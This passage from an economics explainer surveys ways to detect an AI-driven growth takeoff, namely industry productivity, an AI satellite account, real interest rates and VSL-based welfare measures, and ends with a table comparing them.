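If a small industry raised its output by 50% in a year without hiring anyone, its productivity figure would show the whole jump, while GDP would barely move. BEA publishes output by industry quarterly, later than its first GDP estimate, and BLS publishes productivity for many narrower industries once a year. A jump across the economy would appear in most industries at once, as the jump in American manufacturing did across that sector in the 1920s.

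Industry figures depend even more on price indexes than GDP does, because errors that cancel out in the total don't cancel out within it. Suppose law firms produce $100 billion of services a year and spend $10 billion of that on AI. The next year both figures are the same, but AI has become half as expensive, so the law firms are using twice as much of it. If statisticians miss the price fall, they make two mistakes:

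| Real value added in the second year | Recorded | True |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Law firms | $90 billion | $80 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 billion |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the AI companies buy nothing from other firms. GDP is right, but in the industry figures the AI companies appear to have made no progress, and the law firms look more productive than they are. Industry figures are better at showing that something has changed than at showing where. If AI companies sold wills directly to the public, statisticians could count those sales as software, so the jump might not appear in the legal industry at all.

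### An AI satellite account

A satellite account is an official side table that tracks one activity in detail without changing headline GDP. BEA has produced one for the digital economy, with annual figures. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that their estimates of computing capacity, spending and quality-adjusted output could be used to build one for AI. The account would bring together activity now scattered across cloud computing, software and professional services. Because the estimates start from computing rather than sales, it would include AI that people use for free.

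They want governments to build this measure before they need it. If AI replaces workers, income and payroll tax revenue will shrink, and a finance ministry would need to know how large the AI sector is before taxing that sector instead.

Such an account would clearly show a jump in AI, but perhaps too readily. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real AI GDP has grown more than 25-fold a year since 2023, with little visible effect on the rest of the economy. An alarm based on that figure would have gone off in 2024. The account also wouldn't cover jumps in other technologies or show whether customers were doing anything useful with the AI they bought.

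Some of the inputs are also weak. Korinek and McKelvey assume that the rental price of each type of chip stays constant, so a shortage that pushed up rents would not appear in their spending figures. They also assume that AI companies' profit margins are stable. Better data from the companies would fix both problems.

### Real interest rates

Investors can react to AI before it changes the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise sharply if people expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates.

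The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer consuming now to later, g is consumption growth, and σ is how willing people are to move spending between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, consumption growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Interest rates would move much less if investors thought transformative AI was possible but unlikely. Suppose everyone expects 1% growth for ten years, followed by a 10% chance of 30% growth for the next twenty. A 30-year bond pays a fixed sum, which would be worth almost nothing to people who had become extremely rich, so its price falls by about 10%. Spread over 30 years, that raises its yield from 2% to only about 2.35%. With a 50% chance, the yield would be 4.3%. A modest rise in rates could therefore reflect either a serious possibility of takeoff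 or the ordinary things that move bond prices.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their growth forecasts for the next ten years by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. The relationship was statistically significant in nearly all tests, but changes in expected growth explained at most about a tenth of the changes in rates. Forecasters did not expect anything like 30% growth in any of the countries, so applying the result to a takeoff is a large extrapolation.

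In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year real interest rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. Professional forecasters have since become slightly more optimistic. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that their median forecast of productivity growth over ten years rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. The long-run real interest rate implied by their forecasts rose from about 1.0% to 1.7%, still far below 31%.

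The most serious objection is that interest rates might fall. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

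In the standard model, this would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth, or a smaller chance of extinction or unlimited abundance. That is a strange response to news of faster progress, so economists have proposed other explanations. The gains from AI may go mostly to shareholders, while bondholders expect to become poorer. Wealthy people may save most of their gains and put some of them into safe assets. Or AI may improve the government's finances, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues, which would make its bonds safer and lower the yield investors demand. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right.

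In theory, too, interest rates could go either way. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* (2025), found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before it arrived. The type of AI model released may also matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

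Chow and colleagues acknowledge two other exceptions. Expected growth gives people no reason to save less if new goods keep an extra dollar valuable however rich they become, as in Trammell's models, or if they care only about how much they have compared with others. In both cases the threat of extinction would still raise interest rates.

Interest rates are available every trading day, and news of an economy-wide jump could move them within hours. A jump confined to one small sector should barely affect them. But without agreement on which way a takeoff would move rates, an observer couldn't tell one from a change in government borrowing or central bank policy.

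### Trammell's alternatives

Trammell doubts that any single index can replace GDP, because people want to know different things about the speed of change. He rejects going back to fixed base-year prices. An index that used them would show a gigantic boom if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, although the main result would be free juice for people at the beach.

He suggests tracking total energy consumption, not only that of data centres, to measure how quickly civilisation is using up the resources available to it. Energy consumption would rise enormously if robots built more robots, but a leap in medicine might hardly change it. He tentatively allows that GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast people feel the world is changing, if their spending roughly reflects what they pay attention to.

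To measure how well off people are, he suggests a method he developed with Charles Jones, based on interest rates and the value of a statistical life (VSL). The VSL is what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 10,000 workers each need an extra $1,370 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2024.

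The VSL can rise because life has become better or because people value an extra dollar less. Interest rates help to separate the two, since people's willingness to save at a given rate shows how quickly they expect the value of an extra dollar to fall. Trammell and Jones derive:

growth in lifetime satisfaction = growth in VSL + ρ − interest rate

Between 1940 and 2024, the American VSL grew by 6.0% a year and the interest rate averaged 4.7%. With ρ at 1%, lifetime satisfaction grew by 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold in total. The usual method, which assumes a fixed relationship between consumption and satisfaction, gives growth of roughly twofold. The formula uses ordinary money values, so it needs no price index. It also includes free services and new medicines without anyone pricing them.

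But it is much too coarse to time a jump. The same calculation implies that satisfaction fell by 0.5% a year after 1980. That may be an artefact of the data, which are estimates for young men once a decade up to 1980 and then a single official figure for 2024. Trammell warns in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that estimates of the VSL vary widely with the method used. People may also have become more afraid of death for reasons unrelated to how good their lives are, such as losing their belief in heaven.

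The choice of interest rate matters just as much. According to Trammell and Jones, if the right rate were four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, satisfaction would have fallen by more than half since 1940. If a takeoff raised interest rates to 31% and researchers took several years to update the VSL, the formula would show living standards collapsing during a boom.

### The indicators compared

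| Indicator | Speed | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cognitive tasks AI could do | Could be years ahead of GDP | All cognitive work that existed in 2022 | Nobody publishes it |
| Computing capacity | Quarterly, from chip sales | AI only | Misses better algorithms |
| Data centres' electricity use | Monthly at best | AI only | Can't rise faster than people build power supplies |
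| AI companies' revenue | Monthly to quarterly | AI that people pay for | Misses free use and falling prices |
| Industry productivity | Quarterly to yearly | Every industry | Price errors shift gains between industries |
| AI satellite account | Probably yearly | AI only | Explosive growth already, with little effect elsewhere |
| Real interest rates | Daily | Expectations for the whole economy | Economists disagree about the direction |
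| Total energy use | Monthly to yearly | Use of physical resources | Little connection with how well off people are |
| VSL and interest rates | About once a decade so far | Nearly everything that affects people's lives | Very sensitive to the interest rate used |
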